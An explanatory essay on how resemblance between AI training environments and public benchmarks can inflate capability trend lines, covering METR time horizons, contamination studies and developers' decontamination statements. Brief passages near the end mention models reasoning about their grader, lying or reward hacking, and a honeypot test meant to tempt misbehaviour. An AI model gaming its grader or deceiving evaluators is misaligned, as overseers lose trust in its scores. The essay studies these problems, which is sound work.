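# Disclosing How AI Training Environments Resemble Public Tests, as a Way to Correct Capability Trends

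## What is a training environment, and how can it distort a capability trend?

AI companies now train large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to do office and software work as well as answer questions. A model doing this kind of work is called an agent. It opens files, runs programs and clicks through applications, and it gets much of its practice in simulated workplaces called training environments. Researchers track agents' progress with public tests. They plot the scores of successive models against their release dates and use the slope to estimate how fast AI is improving and when it might reach a higher level of ability.

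Many of the simulated workplaces look much like the public tests. If the resemblance has grown over the years, part of the rise in scores may reflect better preparation for the tests, in which case the slope overstates how fast general ability is growing. People outside the companies cannot currently tell how large that part is. One possible remedy is for developers to disclose where their training environments came from and how closely the environments resemble the tests used to evaluate their models.

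### Practice by trial and score

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that a developer first sets by training the model to predict existing text. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights further by repeating a cycle. The model receives a written task, called a prompt, and attempts it. An agent's attempt may take many steps. A grader scores the attempt, and the training software changes the weights slightly to make whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely.

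Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, point out that common training algorithms compare several attempts at the same task. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the comparison provides no training signal. Their interviewees therefore wanted hard tasks that a model would solve at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Training also shifts the model's weights toward whatever the grader rewards, which may not be what the developer intended. One interviewee worried about models that search for a published solution, or that look through later versions of a software project, where someone has already fixed the bug.

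A *training environment* is the simulated setting (files, tools, applications) in which a model attempts tasks during reinforcement learning. A *task* is one assignment inside an environment, made up of a prompt and a grader. The *grader* is the program, model or rubric that scores an attempt. People in the industry use these words more loosely, and some say "environment" to mean a single setting together with its single task.

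A coding environment, for example, contains a repository (the complete files of a software project) saved at a point when some of its automatic tests fail. It also provides an operating system and tools to read and edit the code. The prompt tells the model to fix the bug. When the model has finished, the grader runs the tests, so nobody has to read the code. The attempt succeeds if the failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do.

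An office example works the same way. The environment is an imitation of Excel with a raw dataset loaded into it, the prompt is to build a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. One imitation spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often contains only one task, because preparing another repository takes little work.

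### A benchmark has the same parts

A *benchmark* is a fixed public set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. A benchmark for a model that only answers questions can be a list of questions and an answer key. An agent needs something to act on, so a benchmark for agents has to supply a setting, a prompt and a grader, which are also the parts of a training environment. The repository with the failing tests could come from a benchmark or a training environment. Barber and Denain compare this example to SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of bug fixes in open-source software. Running the model through the task becomes training when a developer uses the score to update the model's weights, rather than only recording it as a tester would.

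Training and benchmarking already overlap. An employee of an environment startup told Barber and Denain that customers also asked for environments for benchmarking, though requests for reinforcement learning were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common. Prime Intellect, which runs an open collection of environments, has offered bounties for new ones, and some on its list are based on prominent benchmarks. So at least some training environments resemble a test because somebody modelled them on it.

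The same problem looks worse for testers. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that produces the best-known chart of AI progress. In a January 2026 METR note on the chart's limits, the researcher Thomas Kwa wrote that "anything automatically gradable can be an RL [reinforcement learning] environment". Kwa concluded that testers who want automatically gradable tasks that do not overstate real-world performance at all must, in effect, build more realistic settings than AI developers build for training, which Kwa called hard.

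Training environments and public tests share a structure, which makes it easy for them to resemble each other closely, but how closely they do varies from case to case. Most benchmarks give the model one instruction and let it work to the end, while developers increasingly want environments in which a simulated user replies. A developer's imitation of a website may also have so many bugs that the model learns little from practicing in it.

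### Trend lines and time horizons

A *trend line* is a line fitted to the scores of successive models by release date, and forecasters often extend it into the future. Ordinary scores are poorly suited to this because they stop at 100%, and because a move from 40% to 60% on some benchmark has no obvious meaning outside it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed using a model's *time horizon* instead, which is the length of task the model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

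METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. In symbols, with *t* for the human time, the curve is

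p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, since p equals one half when t equals h. Plotting *h* for each leading model on a logarithmic scale against release date gives the chart. A straight line on that scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

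The original chart showed the horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and found about the same doubling time for the whole period, 196 days, but 131 days for models released since 2023. That set had too few long tasks for the newest models, and METR came to regard readings above 16 hours as unreliable. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the headline numbers, as reported by the news outlet The Information. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about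 tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original pace.

How much weight can these numbers bear? Kwa's note is mostly a list of reasons for caution:

- The horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace on a task, and models usually work much faster than people. It is not the time for which a model can work alone.
- Individual readings are rough. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.
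- Horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. On visual computer use they were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software, partly because the models saw poorly.
- METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, well defined and require no knowledge of a particular workplace.
- Half the attempts fail at the 50% horizon, so nobody can simply hand over all work below that length. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

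Kwa still defended the slope. He thought the doubling rate was among the most important things to estimate, unlike the exact horizon of any one model.

Later reanalysis partly supports this. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those times could, however, shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's curve with a more flexible one and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore gets from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Neither analysis corrects for what the models were trained on before the test.

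### How practice bends the line

Suppose that every model on the chart had practised on test-like tasks to the same extent, and that the practice had stretched every horizon by the same factor. All the points would be too high, but the slope and the doubling time would still be right. If later models have had more such practice than earlier ones, however, each new point rises because of both growing ability and growing practice. This distorts the slope, which is the quantity Kwa most wanted to defend. A forecaster who extends the line assumes that ability and practice will both keep growing at the old rate.

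Practice of this general kind has grown. METR's chart starts with GPT-2, a 2019 model trained without reinforcement learning in environments. Barber and Denain date the current wave to OpenAI's o1, which was trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Developers have since widened the range of tasks and used far more computing power to train on them. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributed the recent faster growth in time horizons to this expansion, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. As of November 2026, that slowdown had not happened.

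The trend may still be accurate, because practice also builds real skill. An agent that has fixed a hundred thousand bugs in training may simply be good at fixing bugs. Only the part of a gain that doesn't carry over to work unlike the test counts as distortion. Changes in training environments could also make a trend understate progress. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments had moved on from tasks in the style of SWE-bench Verified toward imitations of an engineer's whole working day, with an issue tracker and a code editor. Models trained in the newer environments may be getting less practice at SWE-bench Verified and more at some other benchmark. The trend on SWE-bench Verified would then understate progress, while the trend on the other benchmark would overstate it.

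The evidence available to outsiders is suggestive at best. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, links the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which suits fields where a program can check the answer. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Faisal cites a calculation by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, who used data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their own staff's use of AI. He calculated that, at an 80% success rate, models managed real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher, respectively.

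Practice on test-like tasks would produce gaps like these, but so would messiness in the tasks. METR has long reported that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Models have also improved somewhat at judgment. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. We can't separate these explanations using scores alone. We would also need to know what each model had practised.

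### Environment provenance

The missing information is *environment provenance*, meaning where a training environment came from, when it entered training and which tests it resembles. The date matters as much as the resemblance, because the distortion depends on which models on the trend line practiced in the environment and which were trained before it was introduced.

METR can keep its own tasks from leaking. Some are private, and for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and host, it looks for hosting companies that retain no data. These measures don't stop a developer from independently building a thousand tasks of the same type. Such tasks can come from specialised startups, older data suppliers, software companies that help to imitate their own products, or the developer's own staff, and Barber and Denain describe the market as "largely behind closed doors". Even a supplier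 may not know how its environments are used. A developer can use an environment for reinforcement learning, or can record successful attempts in it and train a model to copy them, and one founder said it would be "pretty hard to answer" which of these customers were doing. Only the developer can connect an environment to a particular model and date.

Access to a developer also doesn't guarantee that the public will learn much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was about a different matter, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and METR saw a good deal of internal evidence for it. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

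## Can training on similar tasks raise a score when no test question has leaked?

Training on similar tasks can raise a model's score, sometimes by a large amount, even when developers keep every test question out of training, much as practicing on past papers can raise a student's exam score. The clearest measurements come from models that answer questions. Experiments on agents are newer and smaller, and their results differ on how much of the benefit carries over to other kinds of work.

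### Leaked questions, practice and general skill

An agent's score on a bug-fixing benchmark might rise after training for several reasons. The benchmark's own bugs may have been in the training data, so that the agent partly remembers the fixes. *Train-test overlap* is the extent to which a test's own material appears in the training data. Or the agent may have practised on thousands of other bugs, with the same tools and the same sort of grader. In that case it has never seen a test question, but it has learned where to look first, when to stop and what the grader accepts. The training may also have made the agent a better programmer, in which case it would do better even on work that looks nothing like the benchmark.

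Leaked test questions, optimisation for the benchmark and improved ability can all produce the same higher score, and most real gains are probably a mixture. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) suggests ways to tell them apart. If a model writes out test questions and answers that were not in its input, the test has leaked. If it scores well on the benchmark but badly on modified or freshly written versions, its developer has probably optimised for the benchmark without using the test questions, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". If it also scores well on the new versions, the score is more likely to reflect ability.

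Opinions differ on whether such practice is cheating. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of language models, counted a model as contaminated if it had trained on the same distribution of examples as the test, even when the developer had done this on purpose. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, take the opposite view, because a model that has only learned to predict text is poorly prepared to answer exam questions, and much research and engineering aims to close that gap. They compare such practice to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is at 2,340 metres. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organisers let everyone train that way rather than banning it.

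That seems right for agents too. A company that sells a coding agent should train it to fix bugs. Academic researchers also train for benchmarks openly. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026), for example, describes a way to build practice tasks from the official training portion of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and tests the resulting agents on the official test portion. The paper notes that both portions may involve related ways of using the tools.

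A model's *exposure* to a test is how much it trained on environments similar to that test. Two equally able models with different exposure will get different scores, and a reader who doesn't know about the exposure will attribute the difference to ability. Exposure is therefore a statistical confounder when comparing models. The problem can arise without anyone breaking a rule, and a perfect filter for leaked questions would not prevent it.

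### Fifty-six models and the same lesson

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the size of the problem in 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as assistants. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion weights. The tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step math problems.

The researchers divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Around that time, developers began to describe practices in their technical reports that look like test preparation. Some mixed instructions and answers into the text the model learned to predict. Others rewrote part of the text to resemble question answering, or chose the data mixture that did best on benchmarks. Moving the dividing date by a few months did not change the findings.

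Newer models often use more computing power in training, so the team had to compare old and new models at equal compute. They estimated each model's training compute from its size and the amount of text, and fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where *A* is accuracy, *C* is compute, *c* is the point at which models start to beat guessing, *r* is the score from guessing, and *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The number of interest is θ, the average advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same compute. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, which are very large differences on these tests.

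The team then trained every model on the same data before testing it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections. Each model was trained on the full set three times. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had gained far more from the extra training, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

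As a check, the team also created a gap on purpose. They trained copies of only the older models on the same material, for a single pass, and compared the copies with the originals.

| Average difference in accuracy, at equal compute | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models minus older models, before the lesson | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Newer models minus older models, after the lesson | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
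| Older models with practice minus the same models without | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| The same two groups, after both had the full lesson | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

Training on similar tasks can therefore reproduce the newer models' whole advantage by itself, and giving every model the same training removes it. After this shared training, the fitted equation still explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores and 96% in GSM8K scores, so the models with more compute kept their lead.

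Leaked answers are the other possible explanation, and the team tested for them by changing the question format. The benchmarks ARC Challenge and HellaSwag normally score a model by which answer it rates most likely to follow the question. In that format, newer models were only 0.1 and 1.2 points ahead. When the team listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does, the lead grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points. When the team removed the multiple-choice format from MMLU, the lead there shrank from 6.8 points to 0.8. Memorised answers should have helped in either format, so the newer models had become better at multiple choice and did not necessarily know more.

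Equal preparation removed at least four-fifths of the apparent progress per unit of compute since November 2023 on both MMLU and GSM8K. To measure that progress, the team drew a curve through the best scores at each level of compute, first for the older models and then for all of them, and took the area between the curves. With equal preparation, this area fell from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K.

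Training on similar tasks can also change the shape of a trend. Without it, models did no better than guessing on MMLU until they reached roughly 10²² operations of training compute, after which scores climbed quickly. With 64,000 practice examples, scores began to climb at only about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A forecaster who saw the sudden rise in models without this practice could easily have taken it for a new ability.

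These results come from question-answering tests, none of which required a model to use tools or act in an environment. The training used worked examples, with no reinforcement learning. Similar effects appeared on five further benchmarks and in 36 models trained as assistants. But an agent has much more to learn than a multiple-choice format, so it would be a mistake to apply these fivefold and sixfold reductions to a chart of agents.

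### When a separate test set stops helping

Many benchmarks have a train split for practice and a test split for scoring. The separation is meant to ensure that a high score shows learning rather than memory. The *Oracle Performance Gap* measures whether the separation still makes a difference. A researcher trains one copy of a model on the train split and another on the test split. The second copy is called the "oracle" because it has been able to learn the answers. The gap is the difference between the two copies' scores on the test split.

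If a model scores much higher after training on the test questions than after training on the train split, then seeing those questions helps a lot, and the test is still hard without them. On current benchmarks for reinforcement learning in language models, however, training on the train split does nearly as well.

This could mean that the model has learned the underlying skill so thoroughly from the train split that the test questions add nothing. It could also mean that the two splits are so alike that doing well on one guarantees doing well on the other, whatever the model has learned. Scores under changed conditions favour the second, less flattering explanation. Models trained with existing reinforcement-learning methods score well on the benchmarks but struggle when the type of problem shifts, the difficulty changes, or the question alters a familiar assumption.

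Where the gap is small, a developer could have obtained almost the full benefit of training on the test by using the train split, or presumably a large set of imitations of it. The score could therefore be inflated even if the developer truthfully reports that it removed every test question, though readers may assume that such a report rules this out.

If a model had already memorised a test during its original training on web text, further training on either split might make little difference, and the gap would be small for that reason. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, avoided this problem by writing a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length. On these problems, accurate rewards steadily improved the model beyond its original ability, but random or incorrect rewards did not. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce real improvement,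 but researchers need questions that haven't leaked to measure it.

### Agents trained in one setting and tested in others

The most direct experiment on agents is in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model in one environment and tests it in several. It uses two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, and five environments: an imitation online shop, question answering with a search engine, household chores described in text, a grid world, and a crafting game based on Minecraft.

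An agent's score rose by 15 to 79 points in the environment where it had trained. The average gain was about 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger. In the other four environments, the average gain was only 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger.

Within a single environment, training on some tasks raised scores on others, even harder ones. When the larger model trained only on the easier shopping tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. Someone who tested this agent only in the shopping environment would have seen a large improvement, even though no test questions had leaked.

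Resemblance between environments seems to matter. Training with the search engine raised the larger model's shopping score by 18.5 points, and Xi and colleagues point out that both settings reward good search queries. Training in the grid world lowered the same model's shopping score from 28.6% to 10.3%. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and the agent had apparently come to rely on that list. But grid-world training raised the smaller model's shopping score by 13 points, so the effect also depends on the model. It depends on the order of training too. In runs that combined the grid world and the search engine, the crafting-game score was 15.6 points higher when the grid world came first. This is another reason for developers to record when each environment entered training.

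Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found even less transfer. They trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model in one of four environments (an online shop, household chores, a science laboratory and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban) and repeated each experiment three times. Scores in the training environment rose by 20 to 61 points, but scores in other environments fell in 16 of the 18 comparisons. In one set of runs, for example, training on household chores raised the chores score by 61 points but lowered the shopping score from 38.3% to 30.5% and the laboratory score from 18% to 10%.

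The laboratory involves much the same manipulation as the household, yet training on Sokoban preserved more of the laboratory score than training on the household did. Liu and colleagues conclude that similarity in the text is not the main influence, and they put more weight on how much information the agent must process and how much planning the task requires. They call this evidence only indicative because it comes from four environments. They also note that much of the published evidence for generalization from reinforcement learning comes from new cases within the same domain, such as training on one shopping site and testing on another.

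In one intervention, they added irrelevant details to the household environment, such as the colour of a wall, and trained the model again. From one starting point, the household score rose by 47.7 points with the details and 47.2 without them. But the shopping score was 23.8% with the details and 15.2% without, although the Sokoban score was slightly lower with them. An outsider who saw only the household scores could not have told which model had kept more of its ability to shop.

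The picture is brighter in a study of a much larger model and a more realistic workplace. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, built a simulated retailer of computer parts, with more than 2,500 customers, orders, products and other records, and 23 tools for a support agent to use. They trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion weights, on 1,000 tasks, going through them once. Its success rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also improved on benchmarks from outside the simulation:

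- On the retail part of τ²-bench, it went from 68.7% to 76.1%.
- On Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks across 32 software applications, it went from 18.8% to 25.6%.
- On two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, it gained 4.5 and 2 points.

It is unclear how much of these gains came from general skill. The retail benchmark, like the training environment, covers customer service in a shop, so its 7.4-point gain is unsurprising. The gain on Toolathlon is better evidence, since that benchmark includes work such as grading assignments and managing servers. Even there, Mehta and colleagues found the broadest gains in categories that shared a structure with the training tasks. The team works for Surge AI, which builds such environments. It has so far tested only one model and has not compared simpler versions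 of the simulation.

Before training, GLM 4.6 scored slightly below Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the held-out tasks. After one pass through 1,000 similar tasks, it scored above Claude Opus 4.5 and level with GPT-5.1. On a chart of this benchmark alone, GLM 4.6 would have appeared to overtake a stronger class of model, even though its gains elsewhere were smaller.

The size of the gain also depends on the training method. In *SEAL* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning on 400 BFCL tasks raised average scores on benchmarks with unfamiliar tools by about one point. The paper's own method, which develops the environment along with the agent, produced gains 2.2 to 4.3 times as large. The largest was on the retail section of τ²-bench, where a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 16.7% to 26.3%. These results come from one run per condition.

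These experiments suggest that matched practice very likely has a large effect, but how much it transfers to other tasks is quite uncertain. Leading developers train much larger models on far more environments, and that breadth could well produce more general skill than practice in a single toy world. Breadth would also make it more likely that some training environment resembles any given test.

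### What would show that the gain is real?

Practice also builds real skill, so a developer can reasonably object that the higher score is deserved. To check, we need a measurement that would give a different result if the gain were mostly preparation for one test.

One option is to test models on changed versions of familiar tasks. DeepSWE is a coding benchmark of 113 tasks, which its makers wrote from scratch to limit leaks, according to Epoch AI. A companion called MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks and updates the graders to match. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68%.

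These drops are consistent with narrow preparation, but the modified tasks may also be harder. A fairer comparison would include a model with little exposure to this kind of task. If its score dropped by the same amount, the changes would have made the tasks harder for all the models. If the heavily trained models' scores dropped by much more, their original scores probably came partly from preparation. Memorised solutions could cause the same pattern, so researchers would have to rule that out separately.

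Another option is to build a new test of the same skill in a different setting. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) does this for CORE-Bench, which tests agents on reproducing the results of scientific code. Once agents were scoring close to the maximum on the original, the team added tasks from outside its distribution. A gain on both the original and the new tasks is more likely to be a general improvement at reproducing research.

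The strongest evidence would come from giving every model the same preparation, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. If a newer agent kept its lead over an older one after both had practised equally on tasks like the test, exposure could not explain the lead, but if the lead vanished, exposure would probably explain most of it. This is harder to do for a trend across agents, because outsiders would need access to train all the models, including the old ones.

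Even then, how much of the gain to subtract would depend on what the trend is meant to measure. Someone who wants to know how much a model knows about law or medicine has little interest in its skill at multiple choice, whereas finding a bug, using a code editor and checking the result are a large part of what an employer wants from a coding agent. A company whose work closely resembles the benchmark could accept the score with little adjustment, but a forecaster using the same score to predict progress in scientific research should discount any gain that doesn't appear outside the practised setting.

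## What do developers' decontamination statements cover?

Some AI companies that publish a model's benchmark scores also explain how they kept the benchmarks out of its training data. They do this in *system cards*, the technical reports that accompany new models. Researchers call the removal of copies or near-copies of test material *decontamination*. The methods that companies describe look for leaked questions and answers, but cannot detect training on similar tasks.

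### Cleaning the data for Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes decontamination in detail. Anthropic ran three automatic filters over the training data and then searched the remaining data by hand.

One filter removed any document that contained, word for word, five or more question-answer pairs from a benchmark. This suits multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, whose questions are short enough for people to copy whole. The filter kept documents with four or fewer pairs, presumably to avoid removing those that match by chance.

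Longer tasks need another method, because a training document rarely contains one in full. Anthropic listed every run of 20 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words), called a *20-gram*, in the training documents and the benchmarks, and dropped any document whose 20-grams overlapped with a benchmark's by more than 40%. It did not specify what the 40% is a share of, which can determine whether a document is dropped. For example, if a 2,000-token web page contains a 200-token task, the task accounts for only about 9% of the page's 20-grams. Anthropic would keep the page if it measured overlap as a share of the page's 20-grams, but drop it if it used the task's 20-grams, since the page contains all of them.

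Anthropic also searched for *canary strings*, which are arbitrary character sequences that benchmarks include in their files so that AI developers can find and exclude those files. Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, has one. A canary helps only when it is copied along with the text. Someone who discusses a task on a forum may leave it out, and a supplier that writes its own tasks in the style of Terminal-Bench has no reason to include one.

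Staff then searched the remaining data for descriptions, questions and answers from the benchmarks, trying various fragments and rearrangements. They found little contamination for many benchmarks, but more for AIME, an American mathematics competition. To answer one AIME question, a solver must find a probability as a fraction and add its numerator and denominator. Opus 4.5 mistakenly calculated the probability as 27,903/32,768. Those numbers add up to 60,671, but the model wrote that their sum was 237, the correct answer.

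Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation. It investigated and found that its filters had missed rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers. Unusual formatting alone can cause the filters to miss a document.

Anthropic deserves credit for the admission, but how the problem came to light is a little worrying. The memorised answer stood out because the model made a mistake in the working that led to it. If the working had been correct, nobody would have had a reason to look twice at that transcript.

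The card's most useful information about practice is in its list of corrections. Anthropic had first reported that it trained Opus 4.5 only on the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of grid puzzles in which the model has to work out a hidden rule. It later explained that it had pooled the public training and test tasks, reshuffled them, and trained on the result. The published score came from a separate, semi-private set. Anthropic did not train on that set, but the model had practised on puzzles of exactly the same kind, which readers can take into account when interpreting the score.

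Another such detail concerns BrowseComp-Plus, which tests research in a fixed collection of web documents. In one set of runs, Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 a tool that fetches whole documents, because Claude had trained with full documents for real web searches. The results differed from those without the tool. Anthropic reasonably argued that the tool better reflects how people use the model. The tool also makes the test more like the training environment, which readers would not have known if Anthropic had not explained why it added the tool.

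### What a 20-gram filter misses

Suppose a benchmark task has a 200-token description, which contains 181 overlapping runs of 20 tokens (20-grams). Someone changes every 15th token, 13 in total, by edits such as renaming a customer, replacing "total" with "sum", or moving a file to another folder. At most 14 consecutive tokens stay unchanged, so every 20-gram contains at least one changed token. The measured overlap is therefore 0%, although the task is the same.

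Fewer than 13 changes are enough to get below Anthropic's limit. Each change can break up to 20 of the 20-grams, so six well-spaced changes leave 61 of the 181 intact, or 34%.

| Training document | 20-gram overlap with the task | Removed at a 40% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 100% | Yes |
| A copy with six well-spaced tokens changed | 34% | No |
| A copy with every 15th token changed | 0% | No |
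| A new task with the same format, tools and grader | 0% | No |
| A recipe for soup | 0% | No |

This can happen without anyone trying to evade the filter, because people paraphrase exam questions when they discuss them and developers use models to rewrite text for training.

Checking for shorter runs would catch more of the disguised copies. With every 15th token changed, 91 of the description's 193 eight-token runs (47%) still match, so an 8-gram filter with the same limit would remove the copy. It would also raise more false alarms, since short phrases often match by chance.

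But checking for shorter runs of matching text still doesn't detect a new task that closely resembles the benchmark. For example, a supplier could build a task around a different bug in a different software project, but keep the same code editor, the same prompt layout and a grader that runs the project's tests. If the supplier writes the description afresh, the overlap with the benchmark is still about zero, as it would be for unrelated text. The overlap would be higher if both prompts included the same boilerplate instructions.

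Text is also only one part of an environment. Anthropic's account refers to documents in the training corpus and does not state whether the filters also ran over the prompts and files used in reinforcement learning. Even if they did, they would not have compared the tools or the grader.

A stricter filter would also remove practice that a coding agent needs. Better measures of similarity would therefore be more useful for reporting how closely training environments resemble public tests than for deciding which environments to delete.

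### Checking the answers instead of the data

Developers can also look for memorisation in what a model writes. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of its *System Card* (April 2026). According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on that card, Anthropic used a Claude model as an auditor for SWE-bench. The auditor compares each *patch*, or code change, with the benchmark's official fix and gives the patch a memorisation score between 0 and 1. Evaluators can then leave out the most suspicious tasks and check whether the model still scores higher than an older one.

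Unlike a text filter, this can reveal a leak even when nobody has found the document responsible. But the scores are hard to interpret. A small bug may have only one natural fix, so a competent programmer who has never seen the official patch may write nearly the same thing. A model may also memorize only the detail that the tests require and write the rest of the patch itself.

The auditor also cannot detect a model that has practiced on other bugs, because that model writes its own patches. Excluding the suspicious tasks would not remove any score gain from that practice.

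For images, the notes describe a filter based on perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints that stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. The notes also explain that Anthropic chose its method case by case, depending on whether it could write equally hard variants of the benchmark's tasks. Variants are a good test of memorization, but they usually keep the format, the tools and the grader, so practice with those helps on the variants too.

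Another approach is to use a test that did not exist when the model was trained. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's model, describes an internal evaluation called ExploitBench (June–August 2026), which OpenAI built to answer the objection that models may have seen historical software vulnerabilities during training. Testing on a new vulnerability answers that objection but does not show how often the model has practised attacking the same kind of software.

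New tests can also become contaminated quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 on 49 research-level mathematics problems drawn from paper abstracts that appeared in June. The model got 91% of them right without tools. Anthropic had not checked whether the model's training data, which also ran to June, included any of the abstracts, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that some may have been included.

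### The newest cards

That card is over 200 pages long and has no separate section on decontamination. Its summary of the training data mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but gives no thresholds or results. It discusses contamination under individual benchmarks. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that the model may use web search to answer, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the test. It also had another Claude model read the transcripts, and marked an answer as wrong if the model had looked it up. These precautions address cheating during the test and don't cover training.

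Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the new card, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the card's training summary and the earlier ones.

The Fable 5.1 card does discuss training environments, but in its alignment assessment, which evaluates whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic reviewed training data for signs that the model was reasoning about its grader, lying, or *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score through a flaw in the grader. So Anthropic already inspects its environments and publishes findings about them when it is studying the model's behaviour.

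OpenAI went a step further in the same area when it revised the alignment section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication. It clarified which evaluations it had built after training and explained how one of them, a "honeypot" test designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, relates to the training. Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model was trained to behave well in a very similar situation. The same applies to a bug-fixing score, and a developer that can describe how its training relates to a honeypot can probably do so for a coding benchmark too.

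OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the EU's AI Act, states that its disclosures about the types and quantities of data apply to GPT-6 Astra and to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. A single description is convenient for general information about data, but it is unhelpful for a trend line because it cannot show whether the practice changed between releases.

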